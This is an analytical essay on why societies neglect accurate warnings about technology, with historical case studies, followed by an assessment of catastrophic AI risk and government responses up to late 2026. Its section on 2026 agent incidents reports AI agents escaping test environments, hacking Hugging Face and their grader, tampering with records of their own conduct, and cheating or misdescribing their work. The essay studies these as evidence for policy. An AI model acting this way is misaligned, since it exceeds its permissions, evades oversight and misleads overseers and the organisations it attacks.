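| Nuclear waste | 1957, National Academy committee | 41 years, to the missed deadline of 1998 | Right about the need for burial; the AEC was wrong about the Lyons mine | Nevada refused, and Congress stopped paying | At Lyons, yes; after 1982, no. Mainly incentives |
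| Data privacy | 1966, Baran | About 48 years, to the broker disclosures of 2014 | Right about linked records; most critics feared one government computer | Companies gained, and the loss fell thinly on everyone | Perhaps in 1974; not after 2000. Mainly incentives |
| Orbital debris | 1978, Kessler and Cour-Palais | 31 years, to the first catastrophic collision | Right about the mechanism and rough date; too early in expecting collisions to rival explosions | Each operator bore a small share of the risk | Very little. Mainly incentives |
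| Leaded petrol | 1922, Clark | Four months, to the first sale | Right about slow, widespread exposure; wrong about who would suffer most | The industry paid for most of the research | Not in 1925. Mainly incentives, which kept a real gap in knowledge open |
| Ozone layer | 1974, Molina and Rowland | About 6 years, to the opening of the hole | Right about the cause; wrong about the size and place | Doubt about the size of the loss, and European exports | Yes. Mainly foresight |

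The lead times depend on the date chosen for the harm. For privacy, 2014 is only the year the scale of the data brokers' trade became public, and the harm could arguably be dated earlier.

Foresight also failed early, over nuclear waste at Lyons in 1970 and over privacy in Congress in 1974. By the 2000s Congress had good evidence on both problems but still did not act.

A lack of means to act came close to deciding the outcome only in 1946, when nobody had a safe way to verify nuclear disarmament. The lack of a trusted site for American nuclear waste was less of an obstacle, since Finland and Sweden found sites once delay began to hurt the companies responsible for the waste.

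### The case for incentives

Countries with the same forecast often responded differently. Finnish and American engineers knew much the same about spent fuel in the early 1980s, but only Finland has licensed a repository for it. By 1978 Sweden, West Germany and France had data protection laws that covered companies, while the American law covered only federal agencies. The United States banned CFCs in nearly all aerosols in 1978. The European Community had access to the same science but settled for a 30% cut.

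When two countries have the same forecast but act differently, the forecast cannot explain the difference. But countries differ in many ways, and officials can believe the same forecast to different degrees.

### The case for foresight

Forecasts often identified the right kind of problem but got its form, size or date wrong, and governments tended to respond to the forecasts as stated. Critics in the 1960s feared a government computer, so Congress blocked the computer and then regulated government files. Ozone models in the early 1980s predicted a small and shrinking loss, so governments did little. Both responses suited the forecasts fairly well, but the first forecast was wrong about the form of the problem and the second about its size.

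Other problems were never forecast. Forethought imagines the scientific and political changes of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into a single decade, and argues that even someone trying hard could not have come close to foreseeing many of the challenges. This is plausible, since James Chadwick discovered the neutron only in 1932, and nobody in 1925 could have described the chain reaction in an atomic bomb.

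However, a problem that nobody could foresee in 1925 may be easy to foresee twenty years later, while there is still time to act. Bohr's warning came a year before the first nuclear test, and Clark's came before the first sale of leaded petrol. Kessler and Cour-Palais published theirs 21 years after the first satellite. The warning about CFCs came 44 years after Midgley's demonstration, and governments took another 13 years to agree on the Montreal Protocol. Ignorance therefore delayed action on CFCs for longer than reluctance did, but the same is not true of waste or lead.

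### What the six cases leave out

The count of five to one does not fairly measure how often each kind of failure happens. All six cases are well known because somebody gave a warning that proved right, so they cannot include harms that nobody predicted.

Suppose 40 technologies each cause a serious harm. Nobody foresees 30 of the harms. Governments receive specific warnings about the other ten, but act on two and ignore eight because of weak incentives. A historian who studies only neglected warnings would find weak incentives behind all eight and miss the 30 harms that nobody foresaw.

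A collection of neglected true warnings also leaves out false warnings, most of which people forget. A warning that people heed in time can look false later, because the harm never comes. Such a collection therefore makes forecasters look better, and governments look worse, than a full record would.

### The famines predicted for the 1970s

In 1967 William and Paul Paddock predicted in *Famine 1975!* that poor countries would soon need more food than America could send. They proposed that the United States sort countries as army doctors sort the wounded. They judged that Haiti, Egypt and India could not be saved, that Libya and The Gambia could manage alone, and that Pakistan and Tunisia should receive food. The idea had sympathisers in Washington. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson had already refused to send wheat to India until it adopted a vigorous family planning programme.

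Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, brought a similar forecast to millions of readers in *The Population Bomb* (1968). According to Air & Space Magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, the director of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked him to write a book quickly, and he and his wife Anne drafted it from his lecture notes in about three weeks.

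Ehrlich's argument began with compound growth. A population that grows by 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and the populations of many poor countries were doubling in 20 to 25. Such a country had to double its food, power, roads and doctors in that time just to maintain its standard of living. Ehrlich believed food production in these countries was falling further behind population growth every year. He concluded that at least ten million people, most of them children, would starve in each year of the 1970s.

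In the first edition of *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would die in the 1970s whatever anyone did, as Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) recalls. The 1971 revised edition extended the period to the 1970s and 1980s.

The population half of the forecast was fairly close. Doubling in 35 years would have taken the world from 3.5 billion people in 1968 to 7 billion in 2003, and it reached that number in 2011. The food half was badly wrong. Farmers used better seeds, more fertiliser and new irrigation methods, and the calories available per person have risen by more than a third since the 1960s. The economist Stephen Devereux counted four to five million famine deaths in the 1970s, most of them due to war. Ehrlich had predicted at least 100 million, which is at least twenty times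 as many. He had also said the world's death rate would rise substantially, but it fell from 12 per thousand people in 1968 to 8 in 2023.

Ehrlich's book opens with flat predictions, and in 1970 he told CBS News that "the end" would come within fifteen years. He later complained that critics had treated his scenarios as predictions, though the book does describe some of them only as possibilities.

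Ehrlich's forecast would have been hard to dismiss in 1968 because it named a problem and a date, and other prominent scientists shared the worry. Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms* calls the warnings overstated but plausible at the time. One difference from the warnings that proved right is that engineers can calculate how spent fuel and debris accumulate, whereas Ehrlich's conclusion depended on how farmers, plant breeders and governments would respond to scarcity. He assumed that they would not respond enough.

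Governments did act on the wider alarm, and Ehrlich's book was one of several sources of it. Many Indian states made sterilisation a condition of receiving water, electricity or ration cards, and India sterilised more than eight million people in a single year in the mid-1970s. China's one-child policy led to millions of forced sterilisations and a huge number of coerced abortions. Ehrlich supported sterilisation campaigns but not their brutality, and did not consider himself responsible for it. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, attacks a tribute in a leading scientific journal for ignoring his support for coercion.

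People can take a warning seriously without adopting the remedy proposed with it. The Paddocks proposed cutting off food aid to India, which would have withdrawn help just before India's harvests improved and might have caused the famine they predicted. Breeding better seeds was worth doing whether or not their prediction was right.

### The European search for false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* is a large collection of neglected warnings, published in two volumes, in 2001 and 2013. The first volume drew twelve lessons from fourteen case studies, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. In every case, governments had received early warnings and taken no preventive action. The editors also asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received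 none they thought suitable.

In the second volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* examined 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation, found by searching the literature and interviewing experts. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. For this evidence, they relied first on reviews by international bodies, then on national reviews, then on individual studies. They classified the 88 cases as follows.

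| Their verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three genuine false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, the safety of irradiated food and a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precautions. A 1994 book they examined dismissed the destruction of the ozone layer, years after scientists had traced it to CFCs.

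The count of four is open to challenge. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that an earlier version of the analysis labelled highly uncertain risks "real" without any demonstrated harm, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

Their definition also leaves out false warnings that did not lead to regulation, so it does not measure how often warnings are true. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism led some British parents to refuse the vaccine, but it does not count because no government restricted the vaccine. If every unsettled case and every alarm without regulation proved false, the total would be 47 of the 88, or 53%. Even that would not be the error rate for warnings in general, because the 88 are disputed warnings taken largely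 from a few books by critics of regulation, and they do not include the famine predictions.

Meynen (2013), writing for an environmental justice group, called the agency's report a must-read but thought its conclusions were too soft.

The swine flu case shows that a false warning can still be worth heeding. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new flu strain resembling the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford obtained $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The epidemic never came, and the government later paid $83 million in compensation.

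The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. Under the cost-loss rule, a $135 million programme was worthwhile if the probability of a similar pandemic was above about 3.5%, or 7% if the programme would have prevented only half the loss. Ford's advisers had good reason to put the probability higher, because every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. But the committee never properly discussed one adviser's suggestion to make the vaccine and store it until the danger became clearer.

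### How many false alarms are worth paying for

The same arithmetic applies to a series of warnings. Suppose one warning in four proves true and each precaution costs 2 units. Heeding four warnings costs 8 and prevents one loss, so society benefits only if that loss is greater than 8. If the loss is 100, society gains 92. If it is 6, society ends up 2 worse off.

When the loss is 100, heeding every warning is worthwhile even if only one in 49 is true. The economist Talbot Page made the general argument in 1978. In the National Academies' summary, if an activity's possible harm is many times greater than its benefit, a reasonable doubt about its safety may be enough to justify acting.

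When the possible loss is smaller, officials' ability to tell true warnings from false ones matters more. If they could reject two of the three false warnings and keep the true one, they would spend 4 instead of 8, and acting on the remaining two would be worthwhile even for a loss of 6.

The example leaves out two harms. Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, points out that false alarms damage regulators' credibility. A precaution can also harm people other than those it protects, as it did the Indians who lost the ability to have children.

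### Evidence that could settle the question

Researchers could avoid much of the selection problem by choosing a sample of warnings before anyone knew how they would turn out. Edward Lawless came close to doing this in a 1977 book on public controversies over technology. Mazur later re-examined 31 health warnings from Lawless's collection, dating from 1948 to 1971, with decades of extra evidence. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in *Resources*, reports that 18 were true and 13 false. At that rate, a precaution costing 2 units would be worth taking against any loss above about 3.4 units.

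Mazur also found that true and false warnings usually differed from the start. True warnings more often came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution, while false ones more often came from government officials or campaign groups. True warnings were also more likely to appear when the news was not already full of other health scares. The amount of publicity did not distinguish true warnings from false ones.

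This rule would have favoured the papers on ozone and debris, and raised doubts about a popular book that a campaign group commissioned. But it would also have counted against Rachel Carson, who was writing as a journalist when she warned about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring* (1962). Mazur derived the rule from the same 31 cases it explains, so it needs testing on others.

His sample shows how often warnings were right, but not why people ignored the true ones. A fuller study would need two samples. For the first, researchers could use a fixed rule to collect every specific warning about a technology from, say, ten years of congressional hearings. One group would judge whether each warning came true, and another, without knowing those verdicts, would record how officials responded. Researchers would then apply the counterfactual test to the true warnings that officials neglected. For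 the second sample, they would start with serious harms and search for earlier warnings of each. If most of the harms had occurred without any specific warning, lack of foresight would be the greater problem overall, even if incentives explained nearly all the neglected warnings.

The forecasts would also need to be precise enough to be proved wrong. In 1980 Ehrlich accepted such a test from the economist Julian Simon. Ehrlich chose five metals he expected to become scarcer, and they bet on whether $1,000 worth would cost more in 1990, after inflation. The price fell by more than half, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Ten years of metal prices are weak evidence about the limits to growth, but there was no dispute over who had won.

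## Is catastrophic AI risk a foreseen problem going unheeded?

The claim that society is ignoring a foreseen AI catastrophe depends on three premises: the warning is specific enough to act on, it is probably right, and the response is too small for the danger. A catastrophe in this debate usually means mass deaths, damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Ehrlich's famine forecast was specific but wrong, so each premise should be tested separately.

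### How specific the warnings are

In 1951 Alan Turing said that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage, and in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might react too slowly to stop a machine pursuing the wrong purpose. Neither man gave governments a date or a mechanism they could act on.

Dario Amodei and colleagues were much more specific in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They described ways an AI system could become misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. In one example, a cleaning robot earns a reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision. Researchers call this reward hacking. The paper gave engineers failures to test for but did not predict a disaster.

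The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a much wider scope, including misuse for cyberattacks and biological weapons, malfunctions and wider social harm. On loss of control, the report judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving, and that experts disagreed widely about the danger. This assessment can help officials decide what to monitor, but it doesn't include a date by which systems might gain those abilities.

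The most precise warning so far came in September from Amodei (2026), who now runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The essay, which links its title to the July "Pacing the Frontier" letter, calls on companies to slow the growth of AI abilities so that safety work can keep up.

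Amodei's forecast specifies a harm, a mechanism and a period, March to September 2027. But it concerns what a swarm of agents could do, so it could be right even if the harm does not occur. Testing it would require an experiment in a sealed network to see whether agents could build and defend such a botnet.

In the same month, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warned in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems doing AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, compressing years of AI progress into months or less, though they did not say that this would happen. The 22 authors include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two pioneers of the field. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and cite tentative extrapolations in which it completes months-long research projects by mid-2028.

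They fear that AI abilities would then grow faster than society could adapt, and that people would lose oversight of systems that build their own successors. A state or company with a sudden lead could also escape the checks on its power. They want standard reports on how much research AI does, outside evaluation of models that companies use internally, and ways to slow automated research.

The warnings are therefore specific enough to justify testing, reporting and containment, but they are less helpful to a government deciding how much to slow AI development or when to let it speed up again.

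### What an intelligence explosion depends on

The argument for an intelligence explosion depends heavily on a number, *r*, which measures how much progress extra research brings. Each time cumulative research effort on AI software doubles, the software's efficiency doubles *r* times.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research. Doubling the efficiency of the software then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. But the easiest ideas are gone, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work. Twice the workforce does that work, so the time it takes, as a share of the time for the previous doubling, is

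2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2.

If *r* is 1, this equals 1 and progress continues at a steady pace. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. The table is only an illustration, calculated with a first doubling of six months and nothing else slowing progress.

| *r* | Time for each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 119% | Never; progress slows |
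| 1.0 | 100% | Never; progress is steady |
| 1.2 | 89% | About 4 years |
| 1.9 | 72% | About 19 months |

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half of full automation. They acknowledge that the estimates are very uncertain and the model is simplified.

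Several things could slow the process even if *r* is high. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and if those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the experiments have to grow this way. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, and some tasks may be hard to automate. In biology, AI systems would still have to wait for laboratory results.

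There is stronger evidence that AI is automating AI research than that this will lead to an intelligence explosion. Anthropic estimates that AI did 26% of the company's research work in August 2026 with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March, though the company was measuring its own product. Chan and colleagues also report that today's systems sometimes cheat, misdescribe their work and fail at debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish.

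### What the sceptics argue

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against the catastrophic forecasts. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and distinguish inventing a method from the slower work of building products and changing how organisations use them. Factories needed decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar speed, which would leave time to find and correct problems.

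They also doubt that control depends on giving a machine the right values. Companies can limit a system's permissions, monitor it and shut it down, as they do with other hazardous equipment, and they have a commercial reason to avoid products they cannot control. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, and favour measures that make society more resilient over measures that keep AI in a few hands.

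Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, argues that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, lack the understanding of the physical world needed for human-level intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that such systems remain unreliable on problems unlike those in their training data.

These objections apply to different forecasts. LeCun and Marcus may be right about general intelligence, but a system does not need to understand the physical world to break into computers or write AI software. Unreliability can also make an agent more dangerous if it has access to real systems. The slow spread of technology is a stronger objection to forecasts of sudden upheaval across the economy. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that experiments, supply chains and regulation could hold back even superhuman systems. But an intelligence explosion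 would begin inside AI companies, which use their newest models before anyone else, so slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent it.

Ordinary controls have hardly been tried at full strength, which is the strongest point in Narayanan and Kapoor's favour. The weakest part of their case is the assumption that companies will apply these controls carefully because doing so is profitable.

### What AI agents did in 2026

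In July 2026 OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, on hacking exercises. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but according to Chan and colleagues, they set up a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with records of their own conduct. Amodei writes that they also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. This was a form of the reward hacking he and his colleagues had described ten years earlier.

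Other companies have had similar incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments and then entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta has also disclosed a test in which a model went beyond its intended limits.

The incidents are good evidence that agents can exceed their instructions, and the July attack is also evidence that they can cooperate to do so. The incidents are weaker evidence of catastrophic risk, because the companies had given the agents hacking tasks, though not against those targets, and had failed to seal the test environments. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary on Amodei's essay, leaves open whether the hacks reflect uncontrollable technology or industry-wide negligence.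 Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the incidents disclosed by leading labs had caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion.

The AI incidents of 2026 confirm the mechanism that people warned about more than its eventual scale. Similarly, the damage to the French satellite Cerise in 1996 confirmed that catalogued objects in orbit could collide, 13 years before a collision destroyed a working satellite, but it did not show how fast debris would multiply.

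### How probable a catastrophe has to be

Few people who give these warnings claim that catastrophe is more likely than not. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions, about the risks up to 2100. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Median forecast for 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
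|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.4% |

The two groups argued for months and still disagreed widely. Both also underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. One did so in July 2025. This error weakens the case for relying on the lower extinction estimates, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

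Narayanan and Kapoor have argued elsewhere that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, because nothing similar has happened and no theory gives a way to calculate them. Mazur's finding that 18 of 31 health warnings proved true is also of little help in estimating them, since those warnings concerned products already in use and mostly familiar kinds of harm.

The premise that the warning is "probably right" therefore looks weak if it means a probability above 50%, but the cost-loss rule does not require a probability that high. A precaution that halves the probability of a loss is worth taking when the probability without it exceeds twice its cost divided by the loss. The table uses invented costs and two possible losses, the smaller of which is in the range of Amodei's estimate for a botnet.

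| Precaution | Cost | Threshold for a $300 billion loss | Threshold for a $20 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators inside every leading company | $1 billion | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| Slowing AI development for a year | $200 billion | Never worthwhile | 2% |

A small chance of the botnet would justify the evaluators, but the slowdown would not be justified even if the botnet were certain. The case for slowing down depends on larger, less certain losses and on how well people use the time. If a year's delay reduced the risk by 1% instead of half, even the $20 trillion loss would justify slowing down only if that loss were otherwise certain.

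Amodei says he thought a slowdown was pointless in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can study deception and cheating in current models. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how quickly such research reduces the risk.

### What governments had done by late 2026

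Several governments have passed laws on the most capable AI models, some before the incidents of 2026, so the risk has not gone entirely unheeded.

| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Binding; the Commission can enforce them from August 2026 | Requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks |
| California's frontier AI law | Binding since January 2026 | Large developers must make their safety plans public and tell the state about critical incidents |
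| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Illinois law | Audits start in 2028 | Annual independent audits of compliance |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards |
| US-China dialogue | Under discussion | Shared testing methods and an alert channel for serious incidents |

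The European Commission has the strongest powers, including fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, whether they affected the EU, and what the companies have changed since. The newsletter also covers an open letter whose signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the Commission to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. They object that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, publishes the newsletter.

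The EU has also postponed by sixteen months, to December 2027, a requirement that certain organisations using AI in sensitive areas such as hiring or credit assess its effects on people's rights. This delay matters more for discrimination and wrongful decisions than for catastrophic risk, because it does not affect the rules for the most capable models.

American state laws mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation. The law's stricter duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and for a company of that size the maximum fine is 0.2% of revenue. The Illinois audits go further but start late. Federal proposals for mandatory audits, tests and shutdown powers have not become law (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*). On 18 November California published recommendations for further legislation, including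 safety standards and emergency powers, to close what it called a federal oversight gap (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

### Washington's changes of direction

In March 2026 the White House proposed overriding state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's summary in *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). By May the administration was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. Anthropic had just withheld its Mythos model from the public over safety concerns, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes the change partly to models that could find security flaws extraordinarily quickly. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine new models before release. The government then kept its framework private, Nolan reported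 in August in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). Each company is to run its own controls, have an internal team and an outside auditor check them, and assign an independent board committee to oversee the work. The accord creates no legal duties, and Trump said that the companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also sets no common testing method and names no government auditor. President Biden obtained voluntary promises from a similar group of companies in 2023.

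A new Super Intelligence Force of senior officials has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That makes its report due around the start of February 2027.

Congress is considering many bills on catastrophic AI risk but has not passed any into law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the main ones. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and incident reports, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new agency existed. In an exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. However, voters also passed more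 than 40 local and state measures against data centres, so worry about electricity and land may explain part of that figure.

The bills already raise the question of whether federal law should override state law, one of two that have blocked a federal privacy law. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws, and that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Under it, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Hugging Face attack did minimal economic damage, so the government would have had to prove that the next one could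 be far worse.

### Competition between companies and between states

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with Amodei that the industry needed to slow down and promised to let in independent evaluators. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding a model from the public would not prevent an accident inside the company, where the Hugging Face attack began.

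A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and its lead, while every other company shares the added safety. An agreement among companies to slow down would help, but it may be illegal. Amodei says some forms of coordination need government support, and plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged plans to "pace" development. Part of the obstacle is that companies lack a clearly legal way to coordinate, which Congress could provide.

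Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Beijing called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China while asking it to cooperate on safety. China's objection resembles the Soviet one in 1946, that the leading country wanted controls to preserve its lead.

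The two governments have nevertheless agreed to talk. Their leaders announced the dialogue in September, and the White House said the talks would take place by November (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An alert channel takes little to set up and could prevent one government from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack by the other, but it does not limit what either country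 builds.

### How the AI case differs from the earlier ones

The people building AI are warning about it, whereas Kehoe defended leaded petrol and DuPont disputed the ozone theory for more than a decade. A warning against the speaker's own interest normally deserves extra weight, but these warnings may not be entirely against interest. Telling investors that a product may soon be powerful enough to threaten the internet also advertises it, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay. A developer may also welcome rules that bind its rivals, as DuPont did in the 1980s. On the other hand, many of those who signed the paper on an intelligence explosion work at universities, and Anthropic has let outside evaluators in without waiting for others to do the same.

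Private companies lead AI development and hold most of the evidence about it, which makes the situation more like leaded petrol than the bomb. They have the measurements that would settle the dispute about *r* and computing power, and current laws require them to disclose few of these. Independent scientists cannot observe an AI company's internal research the way they could count debris with radar or measure ozone from the ground.

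The greatest difference may be the lead time. Governments took 13 years to move from Molina and Rowland's paper to the Montreal Protocol, which was quick compared with the other cases. If Amodei's forecast is right, the dangerous ability could emerge between March and September 2027. New York's law will be in force by then, but the Illinois audits will not have started, and a new Congress will have had two to eight months to pass anything. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but he proposed legislation with audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

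A response that would have looked vigorous for orbital debris may therefore be too slow for AI. If the sceptics are right that technology spreads slowly, the same response looks reasonable. The judgement that governments have done too little depends on how fast AI is forecast to spread, as well as on what laws exist.

### The weakest premise

The claim that catastrophe is probable is the weakest of the three. The incidents of 2026 support the proposed mechanism, but whether a break-in at one company could lead to a lasting loss of control depends on untested assumptions about how fast AI will improve and how well people will contain it. The argument is much stronger if the claim is only that catastrophe is likely enough to justify precautions. Even a fairly low probability then supports outside evaluation, incident reporting and secure testing, and by that standard the voluntary American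 response is too small. The argument gives less support to a long slowdown.

Several findings would change this judgement:

- Company data showing that experiments must grow along with the largest models would make an explosion driven by software much less likely. Data showing that small experiments are enough would make it more likely.
- If AI came to do most AI research for several years without any marked acceleration, the sceptics would have the better forecast.
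- Agents that spread or resisted shutdown during ordinary commercial use, outside a hacking test, would be much stronger evidence of danger than anything in 2026.
- If the Commission used its powers to order changes at a leading company, or Congress made independent audits compulsory, the response would be much harder to call too small.

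## What the record implies for preparing for advanced AI

Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol thirteen years after the first warning about CFCs. If events had moved ten times as fast, they would have had about sixteen months. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the same tenfold speed-up in their Forethought paper, with a century of progress in a decade. At that pace, the first atomic bomb would have fallen on Japan three months after the Manhattan Project began. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours, and President John F. Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

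MacAskill and Moorhouse base their estimate on the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They expect better software to let the same computers run about ten times as many AI systems each year, while available computing power grows 2.5 times. Together, these could increase the number of AI systems doing research 25-fold in a year. If AI systems did as much research as people at the start of a year, total research effort would be about thirteen times as large by the end. This assumes that the trends of early 2025 continue. Fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less.

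People and institutions would not speed up to match the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. A two-year term of Congress would span twenty years of technical change.

### Preparations that cannot wait

An obvious reply is that advanced AI could solve these problems itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this in some cases. Searching for new drugs by hand today has limited value if AI will soon do it far better, and they see little reason for most people to prepare for nanotechnology now. They think other preparations have to start early, for several reasons:

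- Some dangers may arrive before AI can help with them. Someone could use AI of moderate ability to seize control of a country or a company, and would then also control the more capable systems that came later.
- Treaties and institutions take years to negotiate, and voters and boards take years to replace leaders.
- Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead.
- Officials who cannot use the best AI models for sensitive work, because of procurement and secrecy rules, will lack good advice when they most need it.

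To illustrate the third reason with numbers, suppose a country's benefit from advanced AI rises with the square root of its share of the world's resources, because the first gains matter most to it. If having everything is worth 1, a guaranteed 20% share is worth 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2. Two rivals who both expect a close race should therefore agree to share, but once one of them has clearly won, it no longer has a reason to agree.

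MacAskill and Moorhouse also want people to agree in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. If each advance is modest, people may never agree that anything unusual is happening. Anthropic's estimate that AI did 26% of its research in August 2026 is about half that level, though the two measures may not count the same work.

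### Matching remedies to the three limits

| What limits the response | Remedies | What they change | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight failure | Independent measurement, embedded evaluators, incident reporting | Officials learn of a danger while they can still act | The independent study of leaded petrol that nobody funded after 1926 |
| Incentive failure | Liability, insurance, audits, pre-committed triggers | Those who decide bear more of the loss | Sweden's rule that utilities needed a disposal plan before fuelling new reactors |
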